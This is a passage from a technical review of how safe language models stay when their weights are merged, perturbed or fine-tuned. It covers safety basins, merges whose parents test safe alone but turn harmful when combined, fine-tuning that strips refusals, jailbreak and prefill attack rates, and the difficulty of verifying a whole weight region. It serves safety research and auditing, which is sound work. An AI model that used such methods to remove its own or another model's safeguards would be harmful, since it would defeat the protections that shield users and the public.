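| 0 | 42.4 | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

A blend with only 10% of the base model follows instructions almost as well as the instruct model and scores slightly higher on general knowledge, but its ToxiGen score falls from 86.4 to 58.2. All nine Gemma blends scored higher than both parents on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, by up to 2.4 points. Blending also improved general knowledge, so the higher WMDP scores may be part of the same improvement.

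We should read the ToxiGen scores with some caution. The base model and the first three blends all score exactly 43.2, as we would expect if the test has a fixed set of answers and these models choose the same one every time. If so, part of the drop may come from models being worse at recognising toxic text, rather than more likely to write it.

In Hu and colleagues' tests of Qwen-2.5-7B, all nine blends of the base and instruct models scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, below both the base model (60.3) and the instruct model (82.8). The gap between the blends and the base model is small and might be noise, but the results don't support the paper's argument that the base model is a "safety floor", since it is already public and any blend must be at least as safe. Nothing in the geometry guarantees such a floor either.

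Models with the same accuracy can also follow different rules. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of a language model to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test data. The researchers then tested them on harder pairs, such as "the nurse thanked the pilot" and "the pilot thanked the nurse", which share every word although neither implies the other. Some copies relied mostly on shared words, and others used sentence structure. Copies with the same strategy were linearly connected, but barriers separated the two groups.

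Lubana and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), studied image classifiers that relied on different clues, such as the object itself or an artificial mark added to the training images. They argue that a barrier on the straight line between two models implies that the models work differently, but they also found low-loss curves between models that relied on different clues. Somewhere along such a curve, the clues the model relies on change while its loss stays low. A barrier is therefore a useful warning that two models may behave differently on unusual inputs. The absence of a barrier is much weaker evidence that they behave alike, especially when nobody measured the loss on the inputs that matter for safety.

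### Safety tests of ordinary merges

In an early study of merged language models, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues combined specialist models with safety-trained ones by several popular methods. They used an automated judge to check the answers to harmful requests. The merged models inherited both the specialists' skills and their poor safety. As a remedy, they generated examples of safe behaviour and used them to choose the mixing coefficients.

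In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that the result depends heavily on the base model. They made 120 merges from three base models, two added skills, four merging methods and five mixing coefficients. They sent each merge 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed. Before merging, the share of harmful answers was 20% for Qwen2.5-7B, 17% for Llama-3.1-8B and 48% for Mistral-7B.

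Adding a mathematics skill appeared to make Qwen and Llama safer, with harmful response rates as low as 9% and 7%. Ma and colleagues concluded that this improvement was mostly a scoring error, because the judges had flagged answers to requests for copyrighted text even though a proper check for copying cleared them. Merging in the second skill, a model whose makers had removed its refusals, raised the rates for Qwen and Llama to 61% and 54% at full strength. On Mistral, merges with either skill were worse than the base model, at 51% to 65%. The choice of merging method hardly mattered, since all four gave results within 3.5 percentage points of each other.

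Harmless training data can also make a merged model somewhat less safe. When Ma and colleagues merged Qwen with a version fine-tuned on general instructions, the harmful rate rose from 20% to 28%.

They also tested some merges against prompts adapted to each model. On 50 requests, adapting the prompts raised the rate of harmful answers from 10% to 28% for a Qwen mathematics merge and from 6% to 12% for the corresponding Llama merge. The small sample leaves wide margins of error, but other kinds of attack gave the same ordering. The rate for unmerged Qwen rose from 24% to 48%, so the merge seems to have inherited the weakness. An auditor who used only fixed prompts would have thought the two merges about equally safe.

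A merge can also keep one safety behaviour while losing another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a small model, Gemma-3-1B, to grade medical requests from 0 to 3 by how harmful they are, and another to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They then merged the two with equal weight. The methods they used included TIES and DARE-TIES, which first discard part of each model's changes and then choose a single direction of change for each weight where the models conflict.

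| Model | Harm graded correctly (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading model | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusing model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

Random guessing among four grades would be right about 25% of the time, so the merged models probably refuse many requests they should grade. The two task vectors were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.011), so the two skills did not change the weights in opposite directions. But the refusing model's changes were four to five times larger in each layer, and Choudhary and colleagues think they overwhelmed the smaller ones.

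To test this, they retrained the refusing model on far less data, which made its changes smaller. Grading accuracy was still 10.5% or below for three of the four methods. With DARE-TIES it rose to 20.0%, but refusals fell to 29.2%. The size of the changes therefore seems to matter, but it is probably not the only factor. The experiment also shows that judging models by the similarity of their weights can be misleading. Every layer had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99987 with the base model, closer than the Qwen3 pair above, but the merges still lost most of an ability.

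Averaging can also improve safety. Fine-tuning a safety-trained model for a new task often weakens its refusals. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces this damage while improving performance on the new task. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs* (Thakkar et al., 2024) blended the weight changes from safety training into Llama 3 models specialised in medicine and finance, which made them considerably safer with little or no loss of expertise. In both cases, merging moved a less safe model towards a safer one. These results are a good reason to try averaging as a repair, but they don't show how safe a given blend will be.

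### The rewarded soups hypothesis

All of this would be much simpler if a merge could never score below the weighted average of its parents. Ramé, Couairon and colleagues proposed something close to this in *Rewarded Soups* (2023). They fine-tuned copies of one model by reinforcement learning, each for a different reward, and then averaged the weights to trade one goal off against another. Their working hypothesis was that, for each reward $R$,

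$$R\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\, \theta^{(i)}\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, R\big(\theta^{(i)}\big), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

For two models, this is the same as having no loss barrier, where the loss is $L = -R$. Their experiments with language and image models mostly supported it.

If someone proved the inequality for a reward that measures safety, auditors could certify the convex hull of the parent models by testing only the parents. The right-hand side is never lower than the worst parent's score, so if every parent scored at least 95%, every weighted average of the parents would too.

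The inequality can't hold for all networks, since the two-weight example violates it. To test it on real models, we can compare the weighted average with the measured score for several of the merges above. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Merge and measure | First parent | Second parent | Share of second | Weighted average | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics (Yang and colleagues) | 78.4 | 88.2 | 0.5 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
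| Gemma-3-12B, general knowledge (Hu and colleagues) | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.5 | 41.1 | 44.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen (Hu and colleagues) | 43.2 | 86.4 | 0.9 | 82.1 | 58.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ToxiGen (Hu and colleagues) | 60.3 | 82.8 | 0.9 | 80.6 | 58.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B, refusing jailbreaks (Choudhary and colleagues) | 0.8 | 88.0 | 0.5 | 44.4 | 81.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B, grading harm (Choudhary and colleagues) | 77.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 38.9 | 12.7 |
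| Qwen2.5-7B with mathematics, no harmful answer (Ma and colleagues) | 76 | 88 | 0.6 | 83 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B with mathematics, no harmful answer (Ma and colleagues) | 50 | 42 | 0.6 | 45 | 36 |

The inequality holds in both capability rows and for refusing jailbreaks, but it fails by more than 20 points in both ToxiGen rows and for grading harm. The last two rows use 50 requests each, so the 9-point shortfall for Mistral is about five requests and could be due to chance.

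None of these merges quite matches the setting Ramé and Couairon studied, where the merged models were copies of one model trained by reinforcement learning for different rewards. The failures therefore don't refute the hypothesis for rewarded soups, but they show that an auditor can't assume it holds for merged models in general. In this small sample, it fails more often on safety measures than on capability measures.

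### When one of the parents is untrusted

Unlike the parent models discussed so far, some are deliberately built to make the merge fail. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports experiments with nine language models and four merging methods, in which each parent behaved safely alone but the merged models gave harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time.

If one parent comes from an untrusted source, safety tests of the parents therefore give no useful bound on the merged model's failure rate. Any bound based on the parents' test scores would have to hold for every set of parents with those scores, including sets like these, so it could be no lower than 85.4%. Running more tests on the parents doesn't help, because they may be safe until they are merged. Knowing who trained the parents makes a deliberate trap less likely, but that is evidence about the trainers rather than a property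 of the weights.

The earlier guarantee for merges that change only a linear last layer still holds, regardless of who trained the parent models. For merges that change the whole network, the auditor has to examine the merged model itself. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* recommends attacking merged models directly to look for weaknesses that appear only after merging.

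## How far can a model's weights move before its safety fails?

How far the weights can move before safety fails depends on the direction. In experiments on small language models, random changes to the weights barely affect refusals until the changes are large, but a very small change chosen to do damage can remove them. These experiments test weights in the ball around a single checkpoint.

### The safety basin

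In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "safety basin" for the neighbourhood of an aligned model in which measured safety barely changes. They moved a model's weights along a straight line, $\theta + \alpha \hat d$, and at each step recorded the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse. They used 80 prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and identified refusals by keyword search.

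One line through weight space ran from the base model Llama-2-7B to its chat version, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. The chat model was much safer than the base model, and models close to the chat model on the line were just as safe. This surprised the researchers, because a little fine-tuning is enough to break the chat model's safety. The chat template, which adds standard text and a system prompt to each request, also affected the results. With the template, the base model sometimes repeated the system prompt, and the keyword search wrongly counted this as a refusal.

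Peng's group then tried random directions, scaled so that $\alpha = 0.1$ changes each layer by a tenth of its norm. Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B all stayed about as safe as before near their original weights, then lost their safety almost abruptly farther out. In one direction, Llama-2 still refused to explain how to make a computer virus at $\alpha = 0.25$, but at $\alpha = -0.25$ it complied and could still do arithmetic. At $\pm 0.5$ it wrote gibberish, which the keyword search would count as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. The outer parts of these plots therefore show broken models more than dangerous ones. Scoring the outputs with a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, gave the same basin shape.

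To compare models, Peng's group defined a score called VISAGE:

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-a,\,a)}\big[S_{\max} - S(\alpha)\big], \quad \text{subject to } S(\alpha) < S_{\max}.$$

Here $S(\alpha)$ is the attack success rate, $S_{\max}$ is 100 and $a$ is 0.5. The score is an average over three random directions, and a higher score means a safer model. The condition appears to leave out models that fail on every prompt, so the score measures the basin's average depth better than its width. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.3 and Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 82.0. Llama-3-8B scored 90.4 with Llama-2's system prompt.

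Safety depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Removing the system prompt cut the score of an older Mistral-7B from 74.1 to 20.8 with the weights unchanged, so a region certificate has to specify the system prompt it applies to. Four of the six jailbreak prompts tested worked on Llama-2, but some copies with slightly perturbed weights resisted them better than the original did.

Fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples raised Llama-2's attack success rate on all 520 AdvBench prompts from 0.2% to 85.2%, and Vicuna's from 2.5% to 89.2%. Peng and colleagues argue that VISAGE predicts this risk, since Llama-2 had the higher score and stayed slightly safer. A four-point gap between two models is weak evidence for that claim, especially when attacks on both succeeded more than 85% of the time.

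### Random, worst and fine-tuning directions

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of moving a model's weights equal distances in different kinds of direction. They tested the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. They measured safety with AdvBench and used other benchmarks for general knowledge, mathematics and coding.

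Chen's group tested random directions by adding independent noise to every weight. Qwen's safety score did not change up to a noise level of 0.001 per weight. Its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at 0.003 and to zero at 0.006. Peng's group had thought that the basin shape was peculiar to safety, because capability declined gradually in their tests. Chen's group found basins for every ability they tested and attributes the disagreement to scoring. They marked whole answers as right or wrong, whereas the earlier capability tests used the probabilities the model gave to answers, which change smoothly.

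A model can therefore be changing while its safety score stays flat, because the probability of a refusal can fall a long way before refusal stops being the most likely answer. Chen and colleagues think this doesn't fully explain the basin, since their perturbed models often worded a refusal differently but still refused. Either way, the slope of the safety score at the checkpoint gives little warning of the basin's edge. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) defines a model's sensitivity as the change in its safety score per unit of movement in a chosen direction, which is close to zero on the flat floor of a basin however near the edge is.

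Chen's group used gradient-based optimisation to search for the weight change that did the most damage. Along the direction they found, all the abilities they tested, including safety, collapsed at the smallest perturbation they plotted. The true worst direction is at least as bad, and may be worse because the search could have missed it.

Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. Chen's group tested three on Qwen2.5-7B:

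- The direction towards an official fine-tuned version of the model, Qwen2.5-7B-1M, looked much like a random direction.
- Fine-tuning for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, gave a narrower basin with steeper sides.
- Ten steps of training on harmful AdvBench examples gave a direction in which safety collapsed quickly while the other abilities survived.

They also tried a direction that came from training on code with deliberate security flaws. The safety basin was much narrower along it than along a direction from training on secure code. General knowledge held up equally well along both, so capability tests alone would have missed the difference.

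Chen's group put the radius of Qwen's basin at a straight-line distance of about 251, which corresponds to noise of 0.003 on each of seven billion weights. This figure is rough because the paper uses different noise levels in different places.

| Model | Distance from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on harmful AdvBench examples | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 |
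| Fine-tuned on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Its base model | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 |
| *Radius of the basin in random directions* | *251* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 |

Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the model's weights by only 0.071, about 1/3,500 of the distance to the edge of the basin. Chen and colleagues don't report the fine-tuned model's safety score, so we can't say that its safety had already failed at that distance.

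The base model is also well inside the radius. Hu and colleagues' blends, described in the previous section, lie on the line between the base and instruct versions of Qwen-2.5-7B. If Hu and colleagues used the same checkpoints, their blend that is 10% base model is about 2.6 from the instruct model, or 1% of the basin's radius. Yet that blend did much worse than the instruct model on the toxicity test. The test measures something different from refusals on AdvBench, but the result is a good reason not to treat the basin as a ball of safe models.

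Larger models seem to have wider basins. Peng's group found a wider basin for Llama-2-13B than for the 7B version. Chen's group tested six Qwen2.5 models and found no clear basin at 0.5 billion parameters, while the basin at 32 billion was nearly twice as wide as at 7 billion. That 32-billion-parameter model, released in 2024, is the largest in any of the experiments described here. The 2026 papers discussed below measured basins only in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The largest K2-Horizon model is more than ten times the size of the 32-billion-parameter model, and we don't know whether the trend continues at that scale. We also don't know whether a model with a wider basin in random directions can move further in harmful directions before its safety fails.

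### Why the basin is wider in some directions

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how uneven the basin is. The "alignment direction" runs from an unaligned model to its aligned version, and the "harmful direction" comes from fine-tuning on harmful examples. The table gives the furthest each model could move in each direction while remaining safe, in relative units.

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
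|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The AsFT paper calls this a "narrow safety basin" and attributes it to movement perpendicular to the alignment direction. The harmful directions were almost perpendicular to it, with an average cosine of 0.0006, but so were random directions, at 0.0085, and a model can usually move a long way in a random direction safely. Being perpendicular therefore can't be what makes a direction harmful. Even so, in the paper's tests, a training penalty based on this idea cut the average share of harmful answers from 21.5% to 4.1% when up to a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

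Locking a short list of weights may not be enough to keep a model safe. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) reports that freezing a fraction of the weights did not preserve safety well enough, and suggests that this is because safety information is spread across many directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing a carefully selected 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety. The two findings are compatible because damaging a few important weights can be enough to break a behaviour, while changes to the other weights may break it even when those few are protected.

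### Using VISAGE to compare repairs

Researchers now use VISAGE to judge methods that protect or restore safety during fine-tuning. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They compared plain LoRA with two existing protections and their own repair method, which raises the model's loss on harmful text while limiting the effect on other tasks.

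| Method | Harmful responses (%) | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 24.7 | 21.1 |
| Vaccine | 19.3 | 28.8 |
| SaLoRA | 3.4 | 32.1 |
| Curvature-aware repair | 1.5 | 56.1 |

A model with a better basin score can still be vulnerable to attack. On another model, Llama-3.1-8B, attackers who supplied the first few words of a compliant answer succeeded 63.0% of the time after the curvature-aware repair, compared with 78.4% after plain LoRA.

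In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 examples from Dolly. VISAGE fell from 78.5 to 57.0 when they chose the examples at random, but only to 65.5 when they chose examples whose gradients were neither very large nor very small. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding scores were 67.7, 52.8 and 59.3.

The two papers report scores of 21.1 and 57.0 for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on data from the same set. Both the training and the measurement differed. The earlier paper perturbed the weights by up to 0.5 in each direction, while the later one chose a range for each model and averaged over 100 directions. A VISAGE score is therefore only useful for comparing models within one experiment. For example, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two methods that prepare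 a model to resist harmful fine-tuning. Its own method, BECON, scored 31.8, and an earlier one, Booster, scored 18.8.

In both papers on Dolly, VISAGE also ranks each model's versions in the same order as the ordinary harmful response rate does. VISAGE may measure something extra, but these comparisons don't show that it does.

### How almost every direction can be safe

To see how a wide basin can have an unsafe model near its centre, suppose that a network has seven billion weights and that its safety depends only on how far they move in one direction, $v$. Its safety fails once the weights have moved 0.071 in that direction, a figure we borrow from the table of distances for illustration.

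A random move of length $r$ in $p$ dimensions is spread across all of them, so the part along $v$ is typically about $r/\sqrt{p}$. For seven billion parameters, $\sqrt{p}$ is about 83,700, so a random move of length 251, the full radius of Qwen's basin, shifts the weights by only about 0.003 along $v$. A shift of 0.071 would be about 24 times the typical size, which has a probability below $10^{-120}$. Nearly every model at distance 251 is safe, even though an unsafe one exists at distance 0.071.

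The unsafe model needn't look unusual either. If $v$ involves all the weights equally, reaching the unsafe model changes each weight by less than one millionth. A box that allows every weight to move that far contains the unsafe model.

Real models probably have many sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues prove a more general result for small random moves of length $\eta$, under the assumption that safety is at its best at the starting checkpoint. The expected damage is

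$$\frac{\eta^2}{2p}\,\mathrm{Tr}(F) + O(\eta^3),$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how quickly the model's answers change as its weights move. $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ adds up the sensitivity in every direction, and dividing by $p$ gives the average. If 1,000 directions were equally sensitive and the rest didn't matter, a random move would do about one seven-millionth of the damage of an equally long move within those 1,000.

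Fine-tuning moves the weights in directions set by the training loss rather than at random. An attacker trains the model directly to comply with harmful requests, which pushes the weights in a harmful direction from the start. With harmless data, the first steps may well be perpendicular to the sensitive directions, but Springer's group argue that the path then bends towards them because the fine-tuning loss is curved. They prove that, where this happens, movement in those directions initially grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage at least as fast as its fourth power. Doubling the training time would then multiply this lower bound on the damage by 16.

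A basin plot therefore describes a model's surroundings but doesn't certify them. In the one-direction model, suppose an auditor tests 100 random directions, forwards and backwards, out to a distance of 251 and finds every tested model safe. The auditor can then be 95% confident only that the edge is more than about 0.0065 away along $v$. The plot would almost certainly look the same whether the edge was at 0.071 or at 70. Chen's group der ​ives limited guarantees from random noise, using a statistical test and a smoothing theorem, but these cover most directions or a noise-averaged score, not every model in the ball.

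Searching for the worst direction is a much better test, because a single unsafe model is enough to show that a region is unsafe. But if the search finds nothing, the region could still contain an unsafe model.

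## How hard is exact verification when the weights themselves vary?

An exact (sound and complete) verifier would either prove that every model in a region is safe or show that one isn't. Such verifiers exist for single networks, though they can be very slow. For a region, the worst case is probably harder if many weights vary and the network uses some of them more than once. If the network uses each weight only once and the weights vary independently, the problem stays in the same complexity class as for a single network. The same is true of a segment between two checkpoints, at least for a fixed input.

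### When the weights are fixed

When the weights are constants, only the ReLU units make the network nonlinear. Each one computes $y = \max(0, z)$, so it is either on ($y = z$, with $z \ge 0$) or off ($y = 0$, with $z \le 0$). Once we fix which units are on, the output is a linear function of the input. If linear inequalities describe both the allowed inputs and the unsafe outputs, a linear program can check whether any allowed input with that on/off pattern gives an unsafe output.

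The difficulty is the number of patterns. Three hidden layers of 512 units contain 1,536 ReLUs, which gives about $10^{462}$ patterns. Verifiers avoid listing them all by using a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which combines linear constraints with some variables that must be whole numbers. For each ReLU, let $a$ be 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and let $M$ be a number that $|z|$ can't exceed. Four constraints then describe the unit exactly:

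$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le z + M(1-a), \qquad y \le Ma.$$

A solver can often rule out huge groups of patterns at once, especially if $M$ is small. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compares ways to find the limits that set $M$. Interval arithmetic is the fastest, but its limits can be very loose in deep layers.

The problem remains hard in the worst case. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Does an unsafe input exist?" is in NP because the on/off pattern serves as the proof and a linear program can check it. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that this question is also NP-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. "Is every input safe?" is the opposite question, so it is co-NP-complete.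 No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem quickly, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

Verification is co-NP-hard even for two-layer networks, according to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for deep networks only four units wide. Adding random noise to the weights doesn't help either. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that no exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms. This noise changes the weights once, before verification begins, so the verifier still examines a single network.

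### When the weights are unknown

The two-weight network $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$ is linear in $x$ when its weights are constants. If the weights can vary, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both unknowns, and a linear program can't express their product. Each additional layer adds another factor to the product.

Wurm (2026) showed in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that deciding whether a box of weights contains an unsafe model is complete for the existential theory of the reals, or $\exists\mathbb{R}$. This class consists of problems that can be restated as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It includes all of NP, because an equation such as $a(a-1) = 0$ forces $a$ to be 0 or 1 and so can represent a yes-or-no choice. Most researchers expect $\exists\mathbb{R}$ to be strictly larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.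 The complementary class, $\forall\mathbb{R}$, covers deciding whether a polynomial statement is true for all real values of its variables.

Wurm's result holds even for networks with no nonlinear functions, which are easy to verify with a linear program when the weights are fixed. The result also holds for very narrow boxes. If $P$ is the number of weights, each weight may vary by as little as $P^{-c}$ for any constant $c$ chosen in advance, so tightening the tolerance on every weight does not move the problem into an easier class.

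The proof starts from a kind of puzzle that earlier researchers had shown to be $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete. The unknowns $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_k$ lie between ½ and 2, and there are only two kinds of constraint, $\xi_a + \xi_b = \xi_c$ and $\xi_a \xi_b = 1$. Wurm turns the puzzle into a network whose only input is fixed at 1:

- **Unknowns.** Each $\xi_i$ becomes a weight on an edge from the input to a unit $v_i$, so the unit's value is $\xi_i$.
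- **Sums.** The definition of an unsafe output includes the equation $v_a + v_b = v_c$.
- **Products.** The network uses a new weight $q$ on two edges. One runs from the input to a unit $o$, so $o = q$. The other runs from $v_a$ to a unit $m$, so $m = q v_a$. The definition of an unsafe output includes $o = v_b$ and $m = 1$, which together force $\xi_a \xi_b = 1$.

A model is unsafe only if all of these equations hold, so the box contains an unsafe model exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

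A small example of our own shows why this is harder than choosing on/off patterns. The constraints $\xi_1 \xi_2 = 1$ and $\xi_2 + \xi_2 = \xi_1$ have only one solution in range, $\xi_1 = \sqrt{2}$ and $\xi_2 = 1/\sqrt{2}$. The corresponding network has three varying weights. Exactly one model in its box is unsafe, and a search that tries only weights with finitely many digits will never find it.

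For the safety question, Wurm adds ReLU units that measure how far a model is from satisfying the equations. In our example, they compute

$$h = |q - \xi_2| + |q\,\xi_1 - 1| + |2\xi_2 - \xi_1|,$$

and a model is safe if $h > 0$. Deciding whether every model in a box is safe is therefore $\forall\mathbb{R}$-complete for ReLU networks. Wurm leaves open whether this is also true of networks with no nonlinear functions.

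### What this rules out

Wurm points out that the usual MILP cannot certify a box of weights, because treating the weights as variables makes the constraints nonlinear, and that no other MILP of polynomial size can do so unless $\exists\mathbb{R}$ equals NP. The alternatives Wurm suggests, which include semidefinite relaxations and interval arithmetic, all give up completeness.

Like other hardness results, this one concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier. It also depends on weights with infinitely many digits. A stored model can't have a weight of exactly $\sqrt{2}$. If a region contains only models that a computer can store, an unsafe model's weights are short enough to form part of a proof, and the problem returns to NP. It also returns to NP if the verifier only has to detect models that are unsafe by a clear margin, because they stay unsafe when we round their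 weights to enough digits. (Both arguments are our own.)

Exact checks over finite sets of weights already exist. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) presents BFAVerifier, a sound and complete check of whether an attacker could break a network by flipping one to four of its stored bits, and tests it on networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden units. Checking every storable model in a box would be far harder. For nine billion 16-bit weights, a direct encoding could need up to 144 billion yes-or-no variables for the weights alone.

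### Weights that vary independently

Wurm's proof needs a weight that the network uses twice. If each weight has its own limits and appears on only one edge, there is an exact MILP after all. Suppose a unit receives non-negative values $y_j$ from the layer below, and each weight $w_j$ can be anywhere between $\ell_j$ and $u_j$. With bias $b$, the unit's total $z$ can then take any value in

$$\sum_j \ell_j y_j + b \;\le\; z \;\le\; \sum_j u_j y_j + b.$$

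The limits $\ell_j$ and $u_j$ are constants, so both inequalities are linear and no longer contain the unknown weights. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, used this idea to verify networks whose weights are intervals. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, extended it to inputs that can be negative, and proved that their constraints have no solution if and only if every model in the box is safe.

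Wurm lists the complexity of verifying boxes in which each weight appears on one edge as an open problem. We infer an upper bound from the work of Lechner's group, namely that finding an unsafe model in such a box is in NP. It follows that verifying these boxes is co-NP-complete, like ordinary verification.

Exact checks remain slow. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tried their encoding on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers of 50 units, and the solver did not finish until they merged units to make the network smaller. Lechner's group verified small controllers for three simulated tasks, including balancing a pendulum. When the weights in all layers varied, they proved safety for changes of 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations per weight, which took 96 to 877 seconds.

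Many networks reuse their weights. An image network applies the same filter across a whole picture, and a language model applies the same matrices to every token. A verifier can treat each use as having its own weight. This enlarges the region, so the check is sound but no longer complete.

Mixing coefficients also tie weights together, since a single $\lambda$ moves all of them at once. We can adapt Wurm's proof to convex hulls by choosing a hull that contains the box and adding the box's limits to the definition of an unsafe output, so that models outside the box never count as unsafe. This needs one more checkpoint than there are varying weights, whereas most merges combine only a handful of models. With a fixed number of checkpoints and a fixed input, the problem is in co-NP, because known algorithms can efficiently solve polynomial systems with a fixed number of unknowns once we have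 guessed the on/off pattern. (Both results are our own derivations.)

### A straight path and one input

The simplest region is the segment between two checkpoints, where the only unknown is the position $t$ along the segment. For a fixed input, we can check the whole segment exactly by finding the roots of polynomials in $t$. We know of no published work that certifies a path this way, so we derived the treatment here from standard facts.

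Take the earlier network with two hidden units, $f(x) = v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 x) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2 x)$, but with new weights. Suppose a model is safe if it outputs at least 0.8 when $x = 1$.

| Model | $u_1$ | $v_1$ | $u_2$ | $v_2$ | Output at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Fraction $t$ of the way to B | $1 - 2t$ | $20 - 50t$ | 1 | 1 | see below |
| B | −1 | −30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

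The first unit is on until $t = 0.5$ and off after that, so the output has two pieces:

$$f = \begin{cases} (20 - 50t)(1 - 2t) + 1 = 100t^2 - 90t + 21 & \text{if } t \le 0.5, \\ 1 & \text{if } t \ge 0.5. \end{cases}$$

Setting the first piece equal to 0.8 gives $t \approx 0.428$ and $t \approx 0.472$, and every model between those two points is unsafe. An auditor who tests the eleven models at $t = 0, 0.1, \dots, 1$ would find them all safe, with no output below 1.

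For a deeper network, we work through the layers in order:

1. Each first-layer unit's total is linear in $t$. Find where each total crosses zero, and cut the segment at those points.
2. On each piece, the first layer's on/off pattern is fixed, so the second layer's totals are polynomials of degree at most 2. Find their zeros and cut again.
3. Continue to the output, which on each piece is a polynomial of degree at most $L$ for a network with $L$ layers of weights. Check whether it crosses the safety limit anywhere on that piece.

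If the weights are fractions, a classical method called Sturm's theorem counts a polynomial's roots in an interval without rounding error, so the result is a proof. The method works for ReLU and other activation functions made of polynomial pieces. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) used the same layer-by-layer growth in degree to count how many different sets of answers a network can give on fixed inputs as its weights vary.

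The amount of computation depends on the number of pieces. A unit in layer $\ell$ can cross zero at most $\ell$ times on each existing piece, so a layer of $n$ units multiplies the number of pieces by at most $1 + \ell n$. For three hidden layers of 512 units, the limit is $513 \times 1025 \times 1537$, or about 808 million pieces.

The typical number of pieces may be far lower. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) studied random networks with a single varying input and found that each unit after the first layer adds about one breakpoint on average. If paths between trained models behaved similarly, the same network would have about 1,500 pieces. Nobody seems to have measured this.

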